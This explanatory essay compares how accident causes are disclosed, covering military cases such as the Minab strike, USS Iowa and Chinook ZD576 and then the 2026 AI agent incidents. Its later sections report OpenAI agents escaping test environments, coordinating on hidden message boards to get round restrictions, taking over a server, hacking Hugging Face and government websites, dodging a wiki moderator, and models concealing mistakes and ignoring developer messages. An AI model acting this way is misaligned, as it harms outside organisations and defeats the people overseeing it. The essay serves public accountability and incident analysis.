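American forces used AI in choosing targets in Iran. The New York Times reported in March that Anthropic's Claude model works with the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analysing intelligence, to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. Investigators examined whether AI or other data tools had caused the error. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed people familiar with AI's part in the campaign, said the cause was probably a mistake on the target list.

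Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM but was not part of the inquiry, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. No published official finding confirms that AI contributed to the strike or rules it out.

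The allegation is compatible with the explanation about old data. If a database still listed the school as part of a naval base, software that drew on it would repeat the error, and so would a human analyst. Blaming the AI would require further evidence, for example that it hid the age of the information or that commanders checked its suggestions less carefully than they would have checked a colleague's. Some reporting points to human choices. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

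Meanwhile, the suspicion has started to appear as fact. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks*, an automatically written entry in a public incident monitor, states that an "AI-enabled target recognition error" reportedly killed more than 160 civilians in Iran. The entry's explanation shows that it is based on an article about a contract for detecting naval mines. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view, but a researcher counting AI incidents could easily include this one. The Pentagon could prevent such errors by publishing which tools had handled the school's record and what they had shown.

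The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, without officially acknowledging responsibility for the strike. CENTCOM presumably changed its procedures because it thinks the old ones failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether more AI is a sensible remedy until they know what part AI played in the strike.

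### Speaking early without claiming too much

Officials have good reasons to speak before an investigation ends. On the night of the tanker crash, social media accounts were already claiming that someone had shot the plane down, as The Aviationist's *KC-135 Goes Down in Western Iraq After Mid-Air Incident* (2026) noted. Iran-backed militias said they had done it, according to Long War Journal's *Iran-backed Iraqi militias claim downing of US aircraft* (2026). The crew's families were waiting for news. In Kuwait, a day of silence about who had destroyed three American jets could have raised suspicion between allies, or between the United States and Iran. Minab shows the harm in saying nothing, since Iran's government, which had shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out, largely controlled the story.

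Armed forces should therefore speak early and separate what they know from what they estimate and what they do not yet know. On 12 March, CENTCOM could have announced that two tankers were involved, and that one had crashed and the other had landed. It could have added that it believed no hostile fire was involved, that some early reports conflicted with this, and that it did not know why the aircraft had collided. CENTCOM would then have rejected the militias' claim on the first night without saying anything that *The Atlantic*'s report in May contradicted.

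Saying that "some early reports conflict" would give CENTCOM a better chance of being believed after the next crash, though the phrase might become the headline and give the militias a propaganda victory for a day. The firmer version did not obviously help the families either. In May, a relative of one of the dead said the Pentagon had provided no information except that it was investigating.

If one in ten of the claims that an armed force labels "known" turns out to be wrong, listeners will learn to treat them as estimates. Officials can also abuse "unknown", because they can safely say "under investigation" for as long as nobody sets a deadline. "Under investigation" was a fair description of Minab in the first week of March, but it was a poor description by October, when CENTCOM had had the findings for about six months. A commander who calls something unknown should therefore say when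 the next update is due, and give one on that date even if the answer is still incomplete.

The military can sometimes explain an incident quickly. On 6 December 2026, two days after an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, it said that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft had preceded the ejection (Scripps News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026). This case was easier than Minab because both aircraft were American and the pilot could describe what had happened.

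## Wrong causes, and the outside tests that overturned them

An armed force can admit an accident at once and still lose credibility over its explanation of the cause. Nobody disputed that a gun turret had exploded aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, or that a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter had flown into a Scottish hillside in 1994. In both cases the service blamed men who had died in the accident and could not defend themselves. Outsiders later overturned both findings but never established what caused either accident.

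### The accusation aboard the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of one of the Iowa's 16-inch guns while the crew was loading it, and 47 sailors died. GAO's *Battleships* (1991) describes how the Navy's technical team considered seven accidental causes, such as friction, flame and impact, before adding the possibility of a deliberate act. That September, the Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig, the gun's captain, who died in the explosion, had most probably caused it on purpose.

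The Navy had two main pieces of evidence. Its technical team had found foreign material on a copper ring around the shell stuck in the barrel, and took it for the remains of a detonator. The FBI had prepared a psychological analysis, from which naval investigators concluded that Hartwig was the type of person who could build and use such a device.

The detonator theory changed after the Navy had published its conclusion. The team had first suspected an electronic timer, but an FBI laboratory found no evidence of one. In October the team decided that the detonator had been a chemical device made from calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool. A revised theory can be correct, but the accusation remained in place after the evidence for it was lost, which suggests that the residue had never been strong support for the accusation.

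The Navy also argued by elimination. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* quotes the Navy's claim that "exhaustive technical tests" had ruled out the most logical accidental causes. This reasoning works only if the list of possible causes is complete and the test of each is sound. All six earlier fatal powder explosions in American battleship turrets since the turn of the century had been accidents. If that history made an accident 95% likely before anyone examined the Iowa, and the tests correctly eliminated nine-tenths of the ways an accident could happen, an accident would still have been almost twice as likely as a deliberate act.

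### What Sandia tested

The victims' families, independent experts and members of Congress challenged the finding, according to Sandia Lab News. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and two other members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. GAO gave the technical work to Sandia National Laboratories, which belonged to the Department of Energy and did not answer to the Navy.

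To check whether the suspicious material was unusual, Sandia's scientists looked for the same substances elsewhere in the Iowa's turrets and aboard two sister ships, the New Jersey and the Wisconsin. They easily detected calcium and chlorine, two constituents of the supposed chemical detonator, on all three ships, and concluded that the amounts were normal for a gun turret at sea. Investigators would therefore have been about as likely to find the material without a detonator as with one, so finding it was almost no evidence of a detonator.

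Sandia and the Navy agreed that the powder was chemically stable and that the rammer had pushed the bags much too far, by 21 inches according to the Navy. Crews were supposed to ram powder at 1 to 2 feet per second, but the same machine rammed shells at about 14 feet per second. Each bag held about 94 pounds of propellant pellets standing in layers, often with a few extra pellets lying flat on top to adjust the weight. Sandia proposed that a fast ram could crush the bags against the shell and fracture the top pellets. Burning fragments could then light the black powder sewn into the next bag, which would ignite the whole charge. The risk depended on the ram speed and the number of pellets on top.

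The Navy tested this at full scale at its weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Engineers dropped a heavy weight onto a stack of powder bags from about three feet, so it hit them at roughly 14 feet per second. On 24 May 1990, the eighteenth drop ignited the powder. One ignition gives only a rough estimate of the risk, but if the true rate was one in 18, ten drops would produce no ignition 56% of the time. A short series of tests without an ignition therefore could not have ruled out this cause.

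The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns. The next day GAO told the Senate that Sandia could not corroborate the use of a chemical detonator, and Nunn said this would "essentially eviscerate the Navy's conclusion", as the Los Angeles Times' *GAO's Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory* reported.

In its final report, which GAO published as *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), Sandia could neither confirm nor disprove that the explosion was deliberate. But an accidental overram would have been far more awkward for the Navy than sabotage. The Navy itself found that most of the men in the turret were not properly qualified for their tasks and that the crew had loaded an improper combination of powder and shell. Its inspector general also confirmed that the ship had been running improperly approved gunpowder experiments. Navy investigators maintained that none of these violations caused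 the explosion. They may have been sincere, but the Navy was badly placed to judge because it had so much to lose if the explosion was an accident.

The Navy let its public accusation against Hartwig stand for about two years. In October 1991, Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, announced that there was no clear and convincing proof of what had caused the explosion and expressed regret to Hartwig's family. He defended the original investigation as an honest attempt to weigh the evidence and did not accept Sandia's explanation.

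### Chinook ZD576

On 2 June 1994, Chinook ZD576 hit a cloud-covered hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, in south-west Scotland. The crash killed everyone on board: four crew and 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire had damaged much of the wreckage.

An RAF board of inquiry concluded that the pilots had most probably chosen a rate of climb too low to clear the high ground. This fitted data from the navigation computer, which showed the helicopter flying at 150 knots and climbing at only about 1,000 feet per minute. But the board could not tell why the pilots had flown that way, and it did not find them negligent.

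Two senior officers who reviewed the board's work, Sir John Day and Sir William Wratten, went further and found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree". RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only when there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The RAF had adopted this standard because dead aircrew could not question witnesses or appeal. A working party set up in 1983 had recommended taking accident investigation out of the chain of command. The RAF's leaders rejected that and accepted the strict standard instead.

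In 2010 the defence secretary asked Lord Philip, a Scottish judge, and three senior politicians to re-examine the evidence. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) found that Day and Wratten had misapplied the standard. The engineer who examined the wreckage had told the board that he could not verify whether the helicopter was working properly before the impact, and Day had substituted his own judgement. The two officers had in effect presumed that the pilots were negligent where evidence was missing. Officials had not told the defence secretary of the day that the board and its reviewers disagreed, and the Ministry of Defence had defended the negligence finding for 16 years.

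The engineer thought he would probably have found signs of a malfunction if there had been one. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a malfunction before he looked, and an 80% chance that he would find signs of one if it had happened. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of a malfunction to about 5%. That would justify calling the pilots' climb the most probable cause, but it would leave far too much doubt for a finding of gross negligence under the RAF's rule.

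Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011) records that in July 2011 the Defence Council set the finding aside and the defence secretary apologised publicly. The review decided only that nobody could prove the pilots negligent, though news reports often describe them as cleared. A minister told the House of Lords that Philip had not criticised the conclusions of the board's president "in any way", according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review Debate* (2011). Unlike the Sandia scientists, who had produced new physical evidence, Philip and colleagues mostly compared old evidence with the RAF's own rule, which officials could have done in 1995.

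### Doubts about the engine software

ZD576 was a Mark 2 Chinook, an upgraded version in which software controlled the flow of fuel to the engines. The aircraft had reached its base in Northern Ireland two days before the crash. The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down was still running trials as squadrons began to fly the new version. Philip and colleagues called the changeover "fraught and to some degree chaotic" and found that the manuals were incomplete and sometimes inaccurate.

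Some of the ministry's own specialists doubted the software. The campaigning blog Campaign4Change quotes a draft memo that a senior RAF officer signed days after the crash, contrasting the "ongoing stance" of Boscombe Down's software experts with the efforts of front-line units. Another campaigner's page, *Chinook ZD576 Mull of Kintyre 2 June 1994*, states that Boscombe Down stopped flying its Mark 2s twice that year, the second time on the day before the accident.

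This is better evidence that the RAF should not have been carrying passengers in the Mark 2 than that the software caused the crash. Investigators believed that the crew pulled the nose up sharply at maximum power about four seconds before impact, which they could hardly have done if the engines had failed. A brief earlier fault could still have distracted the pilots without leaving a trace. Philip and colleagues thought the board had taken the software problems seriously but left them out of its findings because it had no positive evidence of a malfunction.

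### The fight over the sealed papers

The victims' families now mostly ask why their relatives were aboard a helicopter that they believe was unfit to fly. Many of them formed the Chinook Justice Campaign in 2024, after a BBC documentary revealed that the ministry had closed some files on the crash until 2094. In the Morning Star article *MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families*, Niven Phoenix, whose father died in the crash, told the paper that many families had trusted the official investigations for decades. They grew more suspicious when they learned of the doubts about the helicopter and of the closed files.

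The government has given an innocent explanation for the closure. A defence minister said that records officials had closed two extracts, in 2019 and 2020, to protect personal information, and that an advisory council had approved the decision (Parallel Parliament, *Chinook Helicopters*, 2026). The long closure was meant to cover the lifetimes of the people named. The minister had earlier told MPs that the papers contained theories about the crash that previous inquiries had aired, and that officials would review the closure in 2029 (Parallel Parliament, *1994 RAF Chinook Crash Debate*, 2025).

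The explanation is plausible, but the families cannot check it without seeing the papers. A judge could read the closed extracts in private and report whether they contain any technical evidence about the helicopter. That would protect the people named and settle whether the ministry had described the papers accurately.

Other papers emerged in May 2026 after a freedom of information request. According to Forces News' *Chinook crash families see newly released documents*, the campaign's lawyers said the papers showed officials trying to shut down discussion of technical faults. One document sets out Wratten's plans for answering alternative theories. Officials who sincerely believed in pilot error might also have wanted to rebut other theories, so the plans are stronger evidence that officials had closed their minds than that they knew of a fault. The release also exposed sensitive personal,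 financial and legal details about the bereaved families, as STV News' *MoD accused of ‘callous disregard’ for Chinook families after FOI disclosure* reported, even though the ministry cited privacy as its reason for sealing other papers.

On 14 July 2026, a High Court judge refused to let the families challenge the ministry's decision not to hold a new investigation. STV News' *Legal challenge over 1994 Chinook crash thrown out by High Court judge* reports that he thought they could have sued after the 2011 review and had come too late. He did not decide whether the helicopter was airworthy. By late September, the ministry was preparing to present its own internal review to Parliament, and the families were asking the prime minister for a judge-led one (Baker, 2026, *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM*). The campaign still called the ministry's review "not credible"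 on its website, which was updated after Robert Burke, a former RAF test pilot who had supported the families, died on 26 October.

### When an inquiry stops at the operator

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that military inquiries often overlook software decisions that officials and contractors made years before an accident. Serving operators usually staff the inquiries and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The official report on the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, for example, never names the company that developed the ship's combat system. Ding blames many accidents on "waterfall" development, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Its users don't try it until major changes have become too expensive.

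Ding's main recent naval example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned suddenly to port near Singapore on 21 August 2017 and hit an oil tanker. Ten of its sailors died. The captain had put the steering system into a backup mode in which sailors at different stations could take control, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, concluded that this design had made the crew's errors more likely. Sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but kept the contractor, Northrop Grumman, to redesign the controls.

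The crew also made serious mistakes. The sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued and had too little training on the system, and the captain habitually used the backup mode even though it removed safeguards. Ding acknowledges this but points out that the poor manuals would have hampered even a good crew.

In other accidents the crew bears much more of the blame. Two months before the McCain's collision, seven sailors died when another destroyer, the USS Fitzgerald, hit a container ship off Japan. The same civilian agency mainly blamed the bridge team, which had a duty to give way and did not act in time. In June 1994 a B-52 pilot practising for an air show in Washington State banked too steeply near the ground and crashed, killing himself and three others. He had flown recklessly before, and his commanders had let him continue. Investigators had good reason to look beyond the cockpit in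 that case too, but they would have found a failure of command rather than software.

Ding's wider theory has weaker support than his account of the McCain. He describes waterfall development as typical of American military software, so it must also lie behind many systems that have never had a serious accident, and finding it behind three accidents proves little. His contrasting case, an Air Force planning tool that engineers developed with constant feedback from users, concerns a single 17-day evacuation. The sailors' habit of disabling the touch screen is better evidence, because it shows they had trouble with the design before anyone needed an explanation for a collision. To separate the two causes, the Navy could put rested, well-trained crews in a simulator with the McCain's controls and see how often they lost track of who was steering.

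### One accident, two inquiries

The US military usually investigates a serious aircraft accident twice. A safety board works out how to prevent similar accidents, and its report is largely confidential. A legal board then writes a public report, which the service can also use to decide on discipline and compensation. The legal board receives factual evidence from the safety board, such as flight data and analyses of the wreckage, but has to interview the witnesses again.

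Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them or to support a lawsuit. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt has good reason to hide the mistake from a legal board, but if the mechanic admits it to a safety board, the service can check the same bolt on every other aircraft within days. Manufacturers can receive the same promise. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), companies that a pilot was suing over ejection equipment tried to use freedom of information law to obtain confidential statements from a crash investigation. The Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

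The public does not see those statements, the safety board's deliberations, or its conclusions and recommendations. Families may read a public report that blames the pilot without knowing whether the safety board agreed. Outsiders cannot check whether the service carried out its investigators' recommendations. The same service appoints both boards, so the second inquiry is not an independent check on the first.

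Critics can at least examine a public report. In November 2010 an F-22 fighter crashed in Alaska after a malfunction cut off the pilot's oxygen. The Air Force's legal board blamed the pilot, Captain Jeffrey Haney, for failing to notice in time that he was diving. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the facts in the board's report did not adequately support that finding, though the Air Force stood by it. The Navy also published the report in which it accused Hartwig. An equally weak conclusion in a confidential report could have gone unchallenged for much longer.

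The case for protecting a frightened mechanic's statement is strong, but it applies less easily to the rest of the safety report. A service could announce whether its two boards agreed on the cause and which recommendations it had carried out without revealing what any witness said. Some witnesses might still speak less freely if they expected their evidence to shape a public announcement, so the services have reason to be cautious.

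### A faulty test or a misbehaving model

When an agent breaks out of a test, AI developers can similarly blame a misconfigured test environment, the contractor that built it, or the model itself. Blaming the contractor identifies who made the configuration error but does not explain why the model exploited it.

Investigators could separate the test's part from the model's by changing one of them at a time.

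| Evidence | Points to the test | Points to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Other models in the same faulty test | Most also break out | Few break out |
| The same model in a corrected test | It stays inside | It looks for another way out |
| The transcript | The agent had been told that the outside systems were part of the exercise | The agent recognised a limit and continued |

Both the faulty test and the model may have contributed. Suppose the model escapes in 40 of 100 runs of the faulty test but only 2 of 100 runs of a corrected one, while another equally capable model escapes in 5 of 100 runs of the faulty test. Either correcting the test or using the other model would have prevented most of the escapes. A developer that blamed only the test's configuration would be right about one cause but would leave out the other.

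Investigators can compare transcripts in the same way that Sandia compared turrets. If an agent writes "this may be a real company" in a run that went wrong, they should check how often the same model writes this in runs where nothing goes wrong. If it does so constantly, the remark is weak evidence that the agent knew it had left the exercise. Investigators also need enough runs, because if a model misbehaves once in 100 attempts on average, a set of 50 runs will miss the problem about 60% of the time. Even a long series of clean runs is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested, since it may then behave differently.

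To find out whether the contractor was responsible, investigators need the contract, the configuration files and their change history, and the messages approving the test. If the developer asked for a closed network and the contractor left it open, the contractor made the error. If the developer never specified a closed network, or saw the open connection and approved it, the developer bears much of the responsibility.

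All of this is possible only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and the test environment. Without them, investigators would be in much the same position as the Chinook board, which could name a most probable cause but had too little evidence to assign blame.

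## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were disclosed

Unlike the Chinook board, which had little evidence to work with, OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, including the messages they had sent one another. At first, outsiders knew little beyond what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed their own incidents over the same few months. These disclosures can be compared by who spoke first, what the first account left out, what changed later and what outsiders could check.

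### Hugging Face spoke first

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The "server" was an internal store of software packages OpenAI let its test agents use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents stuck on impossible tasks start leaving one another notes on the server |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using this message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
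| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again a day later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice about the attack |
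| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare notes and find they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
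| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model powered it. Hugging Face therefore had no reason to shape the notice to help or hurt OpenAI. OpenAI's later account agrees with the notice about the malicious dataset, the flaw in how Hugging Face processed templates, and the weekend when most of the attack took place. This only weakly confirms the notice, because OpenAI could have read it first.

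Matching details that neither company had published are better evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. This description of the match comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could easily have contradicted it.

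The match also limits how much credit OpenAI deserves for coming forward. By 20 July, its victim had the name of its server and had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI promptly announced its responsibility a day later, but it would probably have been identified soon anyway. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of what the company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

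Hugging Face's own notice was incomplete. It disclosed unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face hosts other people's models and has customers to reassure, so it too had a reason to make the attack sound small. But its notice did accurately state that it was still assessing the damage.

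### What OpenAI added in August

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reconstructed the sequence of events from a video of the conference talk. The timeline lists the agents' exploits in detail and includes the server failure in early July. It does not include what the team saw in late May or the alert of 27 June, which both appear in the technical report three weeks later. If the timeline is a fair guide to the talk, OpenAI disclosed its models' actions before the warning signs its staff had missed.

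The technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a reasonable excuse for misreading the alert of 27 June, when staff saw agents probing the network during a test of hacking skills and took this for part of the test. The excuse is weaker for the first week of July, because staff knew by then that agents had given themselves administrator control of a server. Staff patched the flaw, reported it to the server's manufacturer and restarted the tests within two days.

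OpenAI also wrote that in early July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' conversations "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." According to the same report, responders had found the message board on 27 June. Both statements can be true because the first is only about leaders, but a reader who saw only the first could easily conclude that nobody at the company had known.

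Outsiders could check more of the technical report than of most company statements. It named JFrog, the maker of the server software, and gave the public catalogue number of one of the flaws. It quoted Modal, a cloud company, confirming that the agents had not compromised its platform. Either company could have objected. But OpenAI referred to another affected company only as "Organization 1", so readers could not check with that company. OpenAI also said that CrowdStrike, a security firm, had helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, which may limit what it can say in public.

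The report did not mention that other OpenAI agents had spent much of May and June posting on a public website. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review published the same day, did not mention it either. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, and those agents had almost stopped posting by then.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

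On 4 September, four researchers disclosed AI agent activity that the August reports had left out. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for software developers. People had edited the site only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were doing timed research tasks and were supposed to read the internet but not write on it. They found a way to post, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

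The first successful post was on 24 May. Willison writes in a shorter timeline that a moderator noticed the mess and cleaned it up on 2 June. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, one agent detected that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and 33 visited on 26 June. The agents stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had found the wiki and had probably shut the agents down.

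The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, so the sudden stop was unusual. If the research task had been due to end on a random day in the following month, the chance of it ending the day after the first visit would have been only about one in 30. But the visit may not have prompted the stop, since staff might have looked at the wiki because they were reviewing a run that was about to finish. The visits are stronger evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June than that OpenAI shut the agents down.

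Reuters published its own story on the same day as the researchers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

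OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported. The acknowledgement came 76 days after the first visit from an address linked to the company. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees or discouraged an investigation, but Nolan describes the allegation as being about executives, so the denial does not address it.

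OpenAI also did not say when it had learned of the wiki. The date mattered greatly to its critics, and if the company had found out only in late August, it would have had good reason to say so. Its silence therefore counts against it, but only moderately, because it may still have been working out which staff had known what, and companies facing investigations often avoid committing to dates.

### Research finding or security incident

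OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. The Next Web accepted the distinction, because the break-in had security consequences for another company, while the wiki episode looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

This is a plausible account of how staff classified the episode in June. AI researchers often see models cheat at tasks, and they usually write this up months later as a general property of a model. But the episode on the wiki also affected people outside the company. A volunteer was deleting the agents' pages, and collusion.wiki describes agents impersonating the site's moderators and trying to exploit flaws in its software. The agents were also sharing ways to escape OpenAI's restrictions less than three weeks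 before other agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

The explanation is less convincing for August. By then OpenAI had disclosed that one group of agents had built a message board and used it to get around the company's controls, so anyone who knew about the wiki would almost certainly have noticed the resemblance. Nolan reports that Representative Pat Ryan said he and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

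Anyone can check most of the wiki story because the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, removed personal information and published the data for download. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so this would have been weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI confirmed the connection. Outsiders still can't see the agents' private reasoning or OpenAI's internal discussions, so they can establish what the agents wrote but not how the developers interpreted it.

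### The promised framework

In its acknowledgement, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It promised a framework in the coming weeks, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of behaviour it said it had observed in the previous six months.

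*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the cases. During training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another searched public code for exposed passwords, and made up a company's earnings when it could not find the figures.

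In the earliest case, from October, a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service without asking the user. If OpenAI did observe all six cases in the previous six months, this one went unnoticed for more than four months.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, go on a slower track for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice before it has finished investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. If reviewers decide against disclosure, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

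Both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki episode would probably have gone on the slow track. Such cases warrant more time because a company should not publicise a security flaw in somebody else's website before the owner has fixed it. But the company can usually withhold the technical details and still disclose that an incident happened. A fixed deadline for the early notice would have dealt with this. The right of appeal has a similar gap, because the framework sends an overruled employee to senior leadership, and the employees who spoke to Reuters reportedly complained about pressure from executives.

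Outsiders also need every report to give the date of the first internal warning, so that they can measure the whole delay. OpenAI would meet its deadline by publishing a case six business days after declaring it ready for disclosure, even if an employee had raised the matter in the spring.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. The framework makes OpenAI easier to criticise because it has published deadlines that it can miss. But OpenAI wrote those deadlines 12 days after outsiders exposed the wiki episode, so they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to exposure than that it had changed its mind about openness.

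### Traces on other people's websites

After the researchers published the wiki data, other people started searching for similar traces. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described their first finds. Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and traded more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. They had also taken crime figures from an FBI database, using passwords that people had left exposed online. The figures were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private database.

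The most important of these searches showed that the incidents began two months earlier than previously known. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looked at urlquery.net, a service that opens a suspicious web address for a user and records what it finds. Agents had been using the service to fetch pages they could not reach directly. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published tens of thousands of these requests on 23 September in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*.

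The clearest early case is from 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program in a web address. Agents used the same technique in thousands of requests from mid-April. The earliest previously reported activity by groups of agents was an attack on a library of software packages that began on 5 May. Cable and colleagues also found simpler attempts from November 2025, but were less confident that the same agents had made them. The latest requests were from 16 September, the day OpenAI published its framework.

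In three cases, agents that had failed to get data by ordinary means tried to hack the website that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health agency. The attempts were small. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any had succeeded, but they could not rule out a success that left no public record.

Transluce connected two of the three attempts to the wiki agents because the targets, methods and timing matched, and because the broader activity on urlquery.net collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. This evidence is circumstantial, but the shared date is the most persuasive part, since two unrelated groups of agents would have been unlikely to stop on the same day. Confirmation came on the day Transluce published, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got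 into several government websites and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

The Australian attempts weaken OpenAI's case for treating the wiki as a research matter. They took place on 20 and 21 June, and the agents behind them apparently belonged to the group using the wiki. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its staff knew about the attempts when they classified the episode. The staff may have looked only at the wiki, in which case the classification was honest but based on too little investigation.

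More findings followed within days. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) covered an investigation by the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security, which listed 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents took was public.

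These findings are not fully independent. Transluce's second report drew partly on the same urlquery.net records as its first, and the lists of websites may overlap. All of the findings also depend on agents having used services that keep public records, and most websites do not keep them.

### How many incidents were there?

In late July, CTech relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's review had found further incidents. One anonymous source said that the incidents were limited in scope and that none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's own network. This may have been true of the cases the source knew about. By September, OpenAI was reporting contacts with dozens of outside organisations, and at the start of October Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) put the total at more than 100. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more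 than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that this total covered only notifications sent by 26 September, so it was already out of date.

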